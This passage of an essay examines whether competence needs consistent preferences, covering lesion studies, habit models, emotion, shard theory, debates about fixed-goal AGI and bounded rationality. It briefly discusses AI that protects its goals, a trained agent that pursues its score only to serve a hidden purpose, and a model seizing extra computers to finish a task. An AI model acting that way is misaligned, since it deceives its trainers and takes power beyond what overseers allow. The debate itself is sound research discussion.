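None of the 13 people with ventromedial damage significantly violated this condition for artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, although four of the 20 healthy people did for gambles. But the patients' preferences were less stable. When the researchers offered other pairs only once, 9.9 per cent of the patients' choices went against their overall ranking, compared with 5.7 per cent for healthy people. The figure for people with other frontal damage was 9.1 per cent, so this experiment doesn't confirm that ventromedial damage in particular makes preferences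 less stable.

These results support a weaker version of the earlier conclusion. Damage to this area seems mainly to make a person's ranking less steady from one occasion to the next, while each choice still reflects some ranking that doesn't go in circles. Yu and colleagues suggest that several brain regions share the work of valuation, so others can compensate when one fails. It is also unclear how much this instability has to do with emotion. A region can represent how much someone wants a pear without producing what we would ordinarily call a feeling, and the patients in the food experiment still had their evaluations but could no longer use them.

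### Habits, reflexes and the time it takes to plan

Planning ahead quickly becomes unmanageable. Someone who has five options at each of ten steps faces 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences. If she could evaluate one every tenth of a second, roughly the time Simon gives for the simplest reflex, she would need more than 11 days. O’Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that people largely avoid this problem by choosing a goal first and reasoning backwards from it to an action. But even this takes time, and someone who touches a hot stove needs to react almost immediately.

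In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a model of when an animal should plan and when it should rely on habit. Imagine a rat that can press a lever for food. A planning system learns where each action leads and what each outcome is currently worth, and combines the two when it has to choose:

$$Q_{\text{plan}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here P is the chance that action a leads to outcome s, and U is what s is worth now. A habit system skips the prediction. It keeps a single number for the action and, in the simplest case, moves it a small way towards each new reward r:

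$$Q_{\text{habit}}(a) \leftarrow Q_{\text{habit}}(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q_{\text{habit}}(a)\,]$$

The number starts at 0, and if α is 0.1 and each pellet is worth 1, it reaches about 0.65 after ten pellets and 0.99 after fifty. Looking up this number takes almost no effort. But if the food then makes the rat ill, the number stays at 0.99 until the rat presses again and gets the new result, whereas the planning system can lower its estimate as soon as U changes.

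In the model, each system also estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the less uncertain system takes control. Planning has control early on because it makes better use of a few experiences. With long training, the habit system becomes less uncertain and takes over, because planning still has some error from the shortcuts that a long search requires. This fits well-known experiments in which moderately trained rats press a lever less for a food that has made them ill, while rats trained for longer often go on pressing. The model also predicts that planning will keep control of an action just before the reward, where there is little to search.

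A rat that works for food it no longer wants is inconsistent, because its habit and planning systems give the same action different values. Yet the rule that produces this lapse also makes the rat's estimates of value as reliable as possible across all the situations where it has to act. Removing the habit system would end the inconsistency, but it would also leave the rat with worse estimates in familiar situations and more planning to do. However, the model describes what would be sensible for an animal with these two systems, and the behaviour of rats with levers is limited evidence about how people run their lives.

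### Anger, loyalty and keeping to a plan

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people make threats and promises that others believe. Suppose Jones owns a briefcase worth $200. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. Smith can steal the briefcase safely if he knows that Jones cares only about money, but not if he knows that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway.

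Anger can therefore save Jones money even though acting on it costs him money. Suppose that thieves always rob him if he is known to be calm, which costs him $200 each time. If he is known to be hot-tempered, they rob him with probability q, and he loses $300 when they do. Anger is cheaper on average if

$$300q < 200, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so it pays if it deters more than a third of the thefts. Loyalty works in a similar way. A business partner who would leave as soon as a better offer came along is a poor partner to invest in, and someone who feels guilty about betrayal can attract partners whom a calculating person would lose.

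Others have to be able to recognise the feeling, and it has to be hard to fake and hard to switch off. If Jones could calm down as soon as he worked out the cost of going to court, Smith would have nothing to fear. This is the exception Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent benefits from acquiring a desire for revenge. Jones's preferences may be consistent at each moment, since once he is angry he wants Smith punished more than he wants $300. But his preferences change over time, and he does better than he would if they were fixed.

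Feelings can also commit a person to her own plans. O'Reilly argues in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* that people value a goal differently before and after they take it up. They weigh the downsides carefully when choosing what to do next, which is why they put off writing an overdue paper. Once they start, progress becomes rewarding in itself and giving up feels bad. O'Reilly and colleagues think this makes sense, because someone who reconsidered her choice at every step would finish very little. The drawback is that the same mechanism keeps people playing solitaire for hours. The change counts as a preference reversal under the axioms, but it helps a person's later self finish what her earlier self started.

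### Emotional actions that have no goal

Some emotional behaviour doesn't seem to aim at anything. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to actions such as jumping for joy or scratching out the eyes in a photograph of someone one hates. The person who scratches the photograph acts intentionally, but doesn't believe that it will hurt anyone. Many philosophers have tried to find a goal behind such actions. Others think there is none, and their argument depends on what something must do to count as a goal.

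A goal normally guides what a person does and determines when she has succeeded. Someone who wants a glass of water reaches for the tap because water comes from it, and stops wanting water once she has drunk. In some emotions, what guides the behaviour may differ from what would satisfy the emotion. An angry man slams a door because anger makes him inclined to hit things, but slamming it doesn't satisfy his anger. In experiments on revenge, people tend to find punishment satisfying when the offender understands why it happened, and slamming a door doesn't bring that about. One process selects the behaviour and another determines what would end the anger, and no single idea of an aim connects the two.

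Slamming a door in anger isn't a choice between outcomes unless we supply a goal afterwards, such as punishing the door, just as Shah's method can supply a utility function for a twitching robot. Without such a goal, the axioms of preference don't apply to it. The behaviour might still be useful. Some monkeys redirect aggression after an attack, and some evidence suggests that this deters further attacks. But deterrence would then be a function of the behaviour, not the monkey's aim, so it would add to the monkey's goal-directed competence only if it also helped the monkey get what it wants.

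### Tools of a coherent agent, or a use for incoherence

Someone who thinks competence requires coherence can accept nearly everything in the case for emotion and habit. A mechanism that doesn't plan can still serve an agent's goals, as an airbag serves a driver's goal of staying alive. An interrupt lets a person attend to urgent needs, a habit saves time, and a common scale makes preferences fit together. Because these all serve the agent's goals, their usefulness isn't evidence that competence is possible without coherence.

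The reply works well for interruption and for the common scale. It works less well for Jones, whose anger deters thieves only because he can't stop being angry when it no longer serves his interests. To keep the reply from becoming circular, we have to measure consistency separately from achievement. Both sides expect people to achieve less without emotion, but they can disagree about consistency. If emotions are the tools of a coherent agent, people who lose them should become less consistent as well as less successful. If inconsistency itself is sometimes useful, or comes unavoidably with something useful, some people who lose their emotions should become more consistent but achieve fewer of their goals.

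People with ventromedial damage have unstable preferences and troubled lives, which fits the view that emotions are tools. The results from other patients fit it less well. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 17 people with damage to one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one rare patient with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on the result. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, but this bias was weaker in people with damage. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that people with a dementia that blunts emotion avoid the usual conflict between choices about sure and risky prizes, possibly because they don't anticipate regret. In another task, however,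 they took more risks.

Impaired emotion may thus make some preferences less stable while bringing others closer to the independence axiom. The dementia patients are the closest example of people who are more consistent but less competent, though their disease has so many other effects that their greater consistency may be unrelated to their difficulties.

A better test would use healthy people and a drug that temporarily dulls emotion. Participants would first name their own goals for the coming weeks. The researchers would then measure the consistency of their choices and their progress towards those goals, with and without the drug. If consistency rose and progress fell, and both changes reversed when the drug wore off, that would be evidence against the link between competence and preference consistency. Competence could still depend on coordination of parts, since the emotions the drug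 dulled might be what normally keeps people working on one plan long enough to finish it.

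## Competence without a single fixed goal

A person can stick with a plan until she finishes it without having one goal that all her plans serve. Nadia, a chemist, spends her week designing an experiment, helping her daughter with fractions and training for a 10-kilometre race. She reasons well from ends to means in all three. But if we ask her what the three activities are for, she may have no answer except that she cares about each. On one view of competence, Nadia lacks nothing, because competence requires means-end reasoning but not a single goal that governs every use of it.

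### The outermost loop

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues along these lines in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. According to nostalgebraist, writers on AI safety often assume that an AGI will have one final goal, that nothing inside the AGI will ever change that goal, and that an "outermost loop" serves it by choosing which of the AGI's abilities to use at each moment. For example, an AGI whose final goal was to cure malaria might be very good at raising money, but the loop would switch it to other tasks as soon as more money stopped helping against malaria.

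In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, another pseudonymous writer, DragonGod, gives a definition of "strong coherence" that amounts to nearly the same thing. At every moment t, a strongly coherent agent chooses roughly the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(s) \mid a\,]$$

where s is the resulting state of the world and U is a utility function that stays the same for the agent's whole life. This is a demanding version of single purpose.

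Nadia doesn't seem to work this way. When a reaction gives a poor yield, she looks for a way to improve it, and no further process checks whether chemistry is still the best use of her afternoon. She is also unsure about some of her values, and a good argument can change them. nostalgebraist thinks an AGI might be like people in both respects.

The usual argument for fixed goals is Omohundro's claim that an agent will protect whatever goal it has. nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with an outermost loop would protect its goal, but points out that this doesn't explain why an agent would have such a loop to begin with.

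### Values that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes how a capable agent could develop without an outermost loop. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates it with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such episodes, those thoughts come to her more readily in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on her decisions a shard, and think human values consist of shards.

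In these terms, Turner (TurnTrout) takes "I value doing well at school" to mean that, in a range of situations, something in the speaker favours actions that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. She need not rank every possible state of the world by how well she does at school. The theory also predicts that people will care more about someone they can see. Turner explains that they probably learned to care about their friends while those friends were in view.

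One simple way to formalise this is to let v_i(a) be how strongly influence i favours action a, and w_i(c) be how active that influence is in situation c. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i(c)\, v_i(a)$$

Nadia's weights for research and family might be 0.9 and 0.05 at the laboratory, and the reverse at the dinner table. A fixed utility function can account for some shifts like this. If her daughter has a fever, for example, an hour at home does more good than usual. But it is harder to explain with a fixed function why her daughter should matter less whenever Nadia can't see her.

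DragonGod uses shard theory to argue that strong coherence may be "anti-natural" for intelligent systems. Fear, play and friendship probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet people and other mammals value them for their own sake. Selection for reproductive fitness alone thus produced animals with many values. DragonGod expects training to have a similar effect on AI systems, since it strengthens whatever computations accompanied good performance in the past. In a follow-up, DragonGod adds that a system with changeable values wouldn't choose to make them permanent, so greater capability shouldn't lead to strong coherence either.

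DragonGod calls the original argument "low confidence speculation", and shard theory itself is still a hypothesis. Its critics object that nobody has described a shard precisely enough to find one in a neural network, and that people seem to inherit some of their biases. But the argument about competence depends only on the claim that people's priorities shift with their surroundings, which is familiar to anyone who has shopped for food while hungry. The evolutionary evidence shows that capable creatures can exist without one fixed goal, but it doesn't show that they achieve as much as they would with one.

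### Goals that take turns

The psychologists Huang and Bargh propose a similar account of human behaviour in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They argue that separate goals guide a person's behaviour, "at times in contradictory directions". The most active goal changes what she notices and what she considers doing, so that everything tends towards completing that goal. They call this the reconfiguration principle. Under their inconsistency principle, her behaviour over a longer period will look contradictory because different goals become active.

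Together, the two principles explain how someone can be both inconsistent and effective. While Nadia is writing a paper, she spots gaps in the data and forgets that her running shoes are by the door. On Saturday morning she studies the hills on the race route and doesn't think about the paper. Her narrow focus helps her with both. But on Sunday she promises her daughter that she will work less, and on Monday she agrees to teach an extra course.

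"Selfish" is a metaphor from biology, meaning that an active goal promotes its own completion even when this isn't in the person's overall interest. So the model only partly supports the view that competence doesn't need a governing goal. It implies that a person can pursue each goal well, but not that the results will add up to what she wants overall. It is also a theoretical proposal, and other theories would predict the same contradictions. Huang and Bargh also claim that goals can guide people unconsciously, but this matters less here because Nadia is aware of all three of hers.

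### When conflict wastes effort

A common reply to nostalgebraist is that an agent with changing goals wastes effort by working against itself. One commenter under *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* compares such an agent to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both use up resources and neither gets what she wants.

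Nadia's divided week may look like a milder case of this, but dividing time between several things isn't wasteful in itself. Suppose she has 56 hours a week for research, family and sport, and that each extra hour of an activity does less good than the one before. We could write the value of her week as

$$V = 3\sqrt{r} + 2\sqrt{f} + \sqrt{s}, \qquad r + f + s = 56$$

where r, f and s are the hours she gives to each. The best division is in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 9 to 4 to 1, which gives 36 hours of research, 16 with her family and 4 of sport. The value is then 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 2 = 28. If she spent all 56 hours on research, it would be about 22. So an agent with a single, perfectly fixed utility function would also lead a varied life.

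Getting the division somewhat wrong doesn't lower the value much either. If Nadia gets absorbed in her laboratory work and spends 46 hours on it, leaving 8 for her family and 2 for sport, the value falls only to 27.4, about 2 per cent below the best possible. The exact figure depends on the square roots, but small departures from the best division generally reduce the value only slightly. This calculation assumes that the weights 3, 2 and 1 capture what she cares about, and someone who thinks that her values depend on the situation might deny that any fixed weights do.

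Other losses don't depend on the weights. On Tuesday, at the laboratory, Nadia misses her daughter's school play to run a test that advances her work by a day. On Thursday, at home, she ignores a colleague's call that would have saved her a week's work, because she is watching television with her daughter, as they do most evenings. If she had gone to the play and taken the call, she would have had more of what she wants from both research and family. Yudkowsky's administrator made the same mistake in his two wards. Nadia makes it because research counts for too much at the laboratory and too little at home.

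Conflict between goals destroys value when the agent could have used the same time and money to get more of one thing it cares about and no less of the others. Otherwise, the conflict is only variety, as when someone runs on Saturday and does chemistry on Monday. She wastes money if she pays for a family cottage and a race entry for the same weekend when she can use only one of them.

Another commenter under the same post argues that an agent's actions have to add up to have large effects, and that the more they do, the more its behaviour resembles the pursuit of a utility function. This is plausible within a project. If a paper takes Nadia 360 hours, she can finish it in ten weeks at 36 hours a week, but only if each week's work builds on the last. Her running doesn't have to build on her chemistry. Both do depend on some of the same things, such as sleep, money and good health, so looking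 after these helps her whichever goal she is pursuing. The commenter similarly expects that an AI with shifting goals would still seek most of the things that are useful for nearly any goal.

### Whether one goal takes over

Even if Nadia's three goals coexist now, one might gradually take over. The commenter who described Alice expects that once agents with different goals become strong enough, the strongest will tend to seize control from the rest. Similarly, a set of coordinated motives within one mind could come to dominate motives that interfere with each other, because the coordinated set would be more effective.

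Of Nadia's goals, research has the best chance of displacing the others. It takes up more of her hours than anything else, so she does most of her planning while thinking about it. She might take a flat near the laboratory, then accept a post with more travel, and find after ten years that she no longer runs and rarely sees her daughter, as happens to some people. But she plans family holidays as intelligently as she plans experiments, so research has no advantage in planning ability, and her daughter will object if she is never home. If research did displace her other goals, she would probably publish more. Whether she would be more competent depends on whether we judge her by the goals she started with or only by the one that remained.

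*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a reason to expect training to produce the same result in AI systems. ("Wrapper-mind" is nostalgebraist's name for an agent with an outermost loop.) Suppose training keeps adjusting an agent to score better on some measure R. In familiar settings, rules of thumb work well and are faster than planning. But if the settings are varied enough, any fixed set of rules will eventually recommend actions that score poorly on R, so only an agent that explicitly pursues R can do well everywhere. The post also argues that training will remove any other goals, because they use up resources the agent sometimes needs for R. It accepts shards as a real stage in an agent's development.

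A critic in the comments replied that you can't tell from an agent's scores what it ultimately wants. An agent that cared about something else might still pursue R during training if doing so served its own purpose. The critic also pointed to humans, who don't plan around passing on their genes even though evolution selected them for it. The possible reply that evolution hasn't selected hard enough is true by definition if "hard enough" means "until the agent pursues R". The argument's defender then shifted to the weaker claim that an agent in varied surroundings needs some way of generating new rules of thumb, and was no longer sure that this had to be a fixed outer loop.

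Nadia needs this kind of general reasoning if a university in another country offers her a job. She can't decide whether to accept by following the habits that divide her ordinary week, so she has to compare research, family and sport directly. Once she has decided, she can go back to pursuing them separately. The critic suggested that an agent could treat general reasoning as a temporary procedure, used when needed. An agent therefore does need to compare its goals in new situations, but it doesn't have to compare them all the time or give them the same weights on every occasion.

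### Whether an agent would choose to fix its goals

One might expect an agent that can modify itself to end its internal conflicts permanently. Human Alice and werewolf Alice could agree to become one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals, which both would prefer to fighting over the switch. Even a commenter who thinks values depend on the situation concedes that sufficiently intelligent parts of a mind should reach such an agreement. Wentworth and Lorell made much the same argument about committees, and Thornley's objections apply here too.

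DragonGod responds by asking whether the reader would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Nadia has some reason to take it, because she would never again miss a school play for a test that could wait. But the pill would also lock in the weights she gives her concerns today. If she took up the cello at fifty, or came to believe she had neglected her parents, the new concern would not affect her choices unless her utility function already provided for it. A detailed enough function might provide for many such changes, but she would have to know in advance what she will learn about herself.

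She can get most of the benefit with less effort by sitting down with a calendar on Sunday evening. She would notice the school play, move the test to Wednesday and arrange a time to speak to her colleague. The following Sunday she could divide her time differently. Another commenter under *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes this sort of agent more generally. It resolves the inconsistencies it notices, at least among things it cares about strongly, and its separate motives gradually stop interfering with each other. But it never comes to maximise one utility function in all situations, because doing so would go against its present preferences.

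This answers the claim that self-modification must end in strong coherence, although the calendar depends on Nadia noticing her conflicts, and she will miss some. Another commenter points out that an agent that refuses to give itself a fixed goal can still build something that has one. Nadia might hire a running coach who cares only about her race time. People could similarly build AI with fixed goals, so this commenter thinks DragonGod's conclusion offers little protection from such machines.

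### Convergent rationality

The AI researcher David Krueger coined the term "convergent rationality thesis" for the idea that AI systems become more rational, or more like agents, as they become more capable. In Shah's summary, the strongest argument for the thesis is that the simplest solution to a sufficiently complex task may be to create an agent and let it solve the task. Krueger thought that several versions of the thesis needed to be distinguished, and that disagreement about it might underlie many disputes in AI safety.

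Shah found a related claim about goal-directedness plausible, but for a different reason. People have goals and will use AI to achieve them, so people and their machines together will have to be goal-directed. Engineers have some idea how to build goal-directed machines but don't know how to get the same result from very capable machines without goals of their own, so they will probably build goal-directed ones. Krueger wanted to know whether very capable machines would become rational even if nobody designed them to be, and Shah doubted that they would.

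Krueger also argued that a system could be dangerous without being very rational. Intelligence has many aspects, and a machine that surpassed people in some of them might outmanoeuvre us while being less rational than we are in others. His example was a system that looks only a million years ahead, which might have preferences that are inconsistent over time and still be extremely competent.

If an agent only cares about outcomes up to some time limit, whether its preferences are inconsistent depends on how the limit works. If Nadia cares only about what happens before 31 December, she may neglect January, but she has no reason to regret her earlier plans as the date approaches. If she instead always looks exactly seven days ahead, then on Monday she will happily take on a debt due next Tuesday, eight days away, and a day later she will wish she hadn't. She will also never spend 20 hours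 on a grant application that brings in money after ten weeks, however large the grant. Shah agreed that an agent with a moving limit, only a few seconds long in his example, would be less rational and less competent. But if the moving limit were a million years, the agent would pass up only projects that took longer than that to produce any benefit. Its preferences would be inconsistent in the same way, but this would have almost no effect on anything it was likely to attempt.

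### Amodei on narrow goals

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei criticises people who think that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He says they assume that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers, he reports, have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models pick up many humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from, and he thinks later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model a new goal.

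In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes a reply from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says that the number of things a machine wants makes no difference, and that a machine that wants only paperclips is just the easiest case to explain. He says the results would be exactly the same if the machine scored each action by adding twice the number of paperclips, three times the number of staples, a thousand times the number of giant clocks and a hundred other terms that level off at different rates.

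Nadia's 56 hours show that Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. Her utility function had three terms, each with diminishing returns to extra hours, and it still determined one best way to spend the week. But Yudkowsky's machine applies the same function to everything it does, and nostalgebraist asked why a capable system should have such a function. Yudkowsky's objection applies to Amodei's word "narrow", but his example doesn't explain why a capable system's goal would be "single" and "coherent".

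In one defence of Amodei, training has shaped a model to write good code when someone asks for it. The model might understand that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing a program and still not be moved to do it, just as a person can follow an argument for trying to rule the world without acting on it. The critics reply that even if such a model is possible, someone else could build a more powerful one that does pursue its goals by any effective means. They are assuming that directing everything at a goal makes a system more powerful, which is the point in dispute.

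TheZvi sees the psychological complexity as a way of coping with limitations, and expects it to disappear as the limitations do, just as it does when people become very advanced in a field. The surgeon with the bad temper seems to have few conflicting motives while joining a blood vessel, but that is evidence of coherence within a task, not across his life. Amodei expects AI systems to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. He and his critics therefore agree that long tasks require coordination over time, but disagree about whether one goal must also govern the choice of tasks.

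## Bounded rationality and the price of being consistent

Nadia takes an hour on Sunday evening to fit just three activities into her calendar. Reconciling everything she wants with everything else she wants would take the whole week. Consistency requires time and thought that she could give to research, her daughter or running, so she has to decide how much of it is worth having.

### What it takes to find the inconsistencies

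Suppose an agent wants to know whether its preferences among 100 options go round in a circle. If it prefers one option to the other in every pair, it only needs to check groups of three, because any longer circle implies a circle of three somewhere. The number of groups is

$$\binom{100}{3} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98}{6} = 161{,}700$$

At one group a second, this takes about 45 hours. Increasing the number of options tenfold, to 1,000, increases the number of groups about a thousandfold, to 166,167,000, which would take more than five years without a break.

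A quicker method is to count how many other options each one beats. For 100 options, this takes only 4,950 comparisons. If the agent's preferences contain no circle, the best option beats 99 others, the next beats 98, and so on down to 0, so two equal counts reveal a circle. The agent can instead give each option a value on one scale, which rules out circles. But real options are often combinations of features. A holiday with 20 yes-or-no features comes in more than a million versions, and even counting wins would need about 550 billion comparisons.

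Checking beliefs for consistency raises the same problem. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine someone who knows 150 people, roughly the size of early human groups, and holds 20 beliefs about each. Her 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take her about 156 eight-hour days.

Even then she could miss a contradiction. Suppose she believes that Ann goes to every party Ben goes to, that Ben went to Saturday's party and that Ann didn't. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The simplest way to check whether a set of beliefs can all be true is to try every combination of the facts they mention. For 60 yes-or-no facts there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations. Testing them all at a billion a second takes about 36 years, and each further fact doubles the time. Shortcuts work in many cases, but nobody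 knows one that works in all of them. Arkes and colleagues cite proofs that reasoning with networks of probabilistic beliefs is just as hard, even approximately.

To check only the beliefs that matter for a decision for consistency, a person would first have to find out which ones matter. Arkes and colleagues point out that she would also need a rule for when to stop looking.

### When to stop looking

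Herbert Simon proposed a simple rule for when to stop searching, which he called satisficing in 1956. A person sets a standard for what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets it. The standard can rise if good options turn out to be easy to find, and fall if they don't. The person doesn't have to compare every option, or even know what all the options are.

Resource rationality is a more recent view that says how good is good enough. It judges a way of deciding by what it achieves minus what it costs to carry out. If h is a procedure for deciding, the best one is

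$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\text{result of } h)\,\big] - \text{cost of running } h\Big)$$

For example, Omar books a holiday cottage from a website that lists 1,000 of them. Each is worth between 0 and 100 to him, with all values equally likely. Reading about a cottage tells him its value, but takes time and trouble worth 1 on the same scale. If he reads about n cottages chosen at random, the expected value of the best one is 100n/(n + 1).

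| Cottages inspected | Expected value of the best | Value after the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 | 80 | 76 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 |
| 19 | 95 | 76 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | −900.1 |

If Omar has to decide in advance how many cottages to inspect, he should choose nine. The ninth inspection adds about 1.1 to the value he can expect, but the tenth adds only about 0.9, which is less than it costs. Inspecting the whole list would get him an almost perfect cottage but leave him about 900 worse off than if he had stayed at home.

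Satisficing does better still. Suppose Omar has found a cottage worth z. The next one beats it with probability (100 − z)/100, and by (100 − z)/2 on average, so one more look is worth

$$\frac{(100-z)^2}{200}$$

This equals the cost of 1 when z is about 86. If he takes the first cottage worth 86 or more, he will inspect about seven on average and gain about 86 after inspection costs, compared with 81 for the fixed plan. In this case, Simon's rule with the right standard is also the resource-rational procedure.

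The next summer, Omar has lost his notes and searches the same list again. If he picks nine cottages at random each year, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that he books the same one twice. He may take a cottage worth 88 one year and one worth 93 the next, although both were on the list both times. Any practical search would leave most of the list unread, so his choice can change even though his tastes haven't. To someone who sees only his bookings, his preferences appear to have reversed.

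He could make his choices perfectly consistent with no extra effort by always reading from the top of the list and booking the first cottage worth at least 86. But those choices would imply that he prefers the fifth cottage, worth 87, to the thirtieth, worth 97, and he would be no better off than if he read the list in a random order. Choosing consistently by his actual tastes across the whole list would take more effort than he can spare.

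Limited thinking can also affect beliefs. People who estimate probabilities from a series of observations make systematic errors, and their answers vary. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021) propose a model in which both come from a trade-off between correct inference and the mental effort it takes. If they are right, some of the variation in people's answers comes from saving effort, much as Omar did when he left most of the list unread.

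### Better rules that choose in circles

Omar's search produces inconsistent choices because he sees different cottages each time. Some sensible rules produce inconsistent choices even when the agent has all the facts. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2022), gives the example of someone buying a car. The simplest rule is to rank the features by importance, choose the car that is best on the most important one, and look at the next feature only to break a tie. Suppose the buyer cares most about an automatic gearbox, then price, then safety. Among automatic cars, she will always take the cheapest, even if one that costs a dollar more is far safer.

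An obvious improvement is to ignore small differences, such as less than $1,000 in price or up to one star in safety. But consider three automatic cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A costs only $400 more than B, so she ignores the price and takes A for its safety. B costs only $800 more than C, so she takes B for the same reason. But A costs $1,200 more than C, which is too much to ignore, so she takes C over A. Her improved rule makes her preferences circular, which the crude rule never does. If a dealer let her swap cars at list price for a $10 fee each time, she would pay him $30 in fees every time she went through all three cars. But few people buy cars that way, whereas the crude rule would expose her to its mistake on every ordinary visit to a showroom.

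She could avoid both problems by deciding what a star is worth. At $500 a star, A is effectively the cheapest, followed by C and then B, and her choices can't form a circle. So the trade-off between good choices and consistent ones applies to rules that are easy to use, not to all possible rules. To do better, she has to put a price on safety, and then on comfort, reliability and everything else she cares about.

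The extra work isn't always worthwhile, either. Arkes and colleagues compare rules that go through features in order with rules that add up weighted scores. The two give the same answer under certain conditions, for instance if one option is at least as good on every feature. They cite a study of 51 decision environments in which at least one such condition held for 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons. If someone has to estimate the weights from a few examples, the simpler rule is likely to predict better, because it relies on fewer estimates that could be wrong.

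Thorstad gives two general reasons why better thinking can be less consistent. First, someone with several ways of deciding can match the method to the problem, but may then use different methods on similar problems and get different answers. Second, a complicated process can respond to more of what matters, but also to things that don't, such as the wording of a question. Thorstad thinks this helps explain why humans seem less coherent than simpler animals.

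Beliefs can be coherent without being accurate, and vice versa. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a South African government with a similar view caused some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who gives a 99.9 per cent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the figures add up to more than 100, but would have approved the treatment. The example shows that coherence isn't enough for good decisions, but not that incoherence helps, since lowering the second figure to 0.1 would make the beliefs coherent and no less accurate.

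Incoherence can still be a useful warning sign. Trpin and Justin simulated agents that treated a drop in the coherence of their beliefs as a sign that some of their evidence was bad. This tended to make their beliefs more accurate when the evidence contained random errors, but to mislead them when it was biased in one direction. When false reports agree with each other, a true report that contradicts them looks like the error.

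Whether an incoherent method counts as best also depends on what we compare it with. In *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, Phillips (2015) imagines a mad scientist who will greatly improve your powers of deduction if you believe both that seven is prime and that it isn't. Accepting the contradiction would gain you many true beliefs. He argues that such cases depend on a questionable assumption about which states of belief count as alternatives. If the alternatives include having the same powers without the contradiction, accepting the contradiction is no longer best. Similarly, a rule that weighs every feature correctly would serve the car buyer better than ignoring small differences, but it may not be a real alternative if she has only one afternoon to choose.

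### Manners, lawsuits and other goals

Some choices look inconsistent only because we have left out something the agent cares about. In an example that Arkes and colleagues adapt from the economist Amartya Sen, a fruit basket with one apple left reaches Mr. Polite at a dinner party. He takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last apple, but he would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, which says that removing an option someone didn't choose, in this case the second apple, shouldn't change his choice.

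Mr. Polite follows one rule all evening, never taking the last piece before everyone has had some. If we describe his options as "an apple" and "the last apple", the inconsistency disappears. Arkes and colleagues conclude that we can't tell whether someone's choices are rational without knowing their goals and situation. Critics found the same difficulty in the money pump. It weakens the evidence that people choose inconsistently more than it shows that inconsistency is useful.

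They also argue that conflicting goals can make consistency impossible. One of their cases is a Virginia doctor named Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient. The patient declined it and later died of a fast-growing prostate cancer. His family sued, and a court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to all his male patients, although he didn't think it was in their interest. He couldn't consistently both avoid lawsuits and do what was best for his patients.

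But someone with competing goals can still have consistent preferences, as Nadia's 56 hours showed. The doctor's preferences are inconsistent only if he weighs lawsuits against harm to patients differently from one patient to the next without a reason he would endorse.

### Animals that should choose in circles

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, describe an animal whose best possible choices would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. As Arkes and colleagues explain the case, the animal is trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit each period and starves if it runs out. Each period, it feeds in one of the available places.

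| Place | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance of being killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

With reserves between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. C is better than B because it offers more food at the same risk. Choosing A over C is odd, given that the animal chooses B over A.

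This happens because Houston and colleagues assume that a place the animal doesn't choose now will still be there later, so the animal can turn to it after bad luck. If there were no limit on reserves, an animal with 20 units that fed only at C would have about one chance in 3.5 billion of ever starving. At B the chance would be about one in 55, and at A the animal would be certain to starve eventually. So an animal with access to A and C can feed safely at A and move to C if its reserves run low. An animal with access to A and B can't rely on recovering as quickly at B, so it has to build up its reserves while it can.

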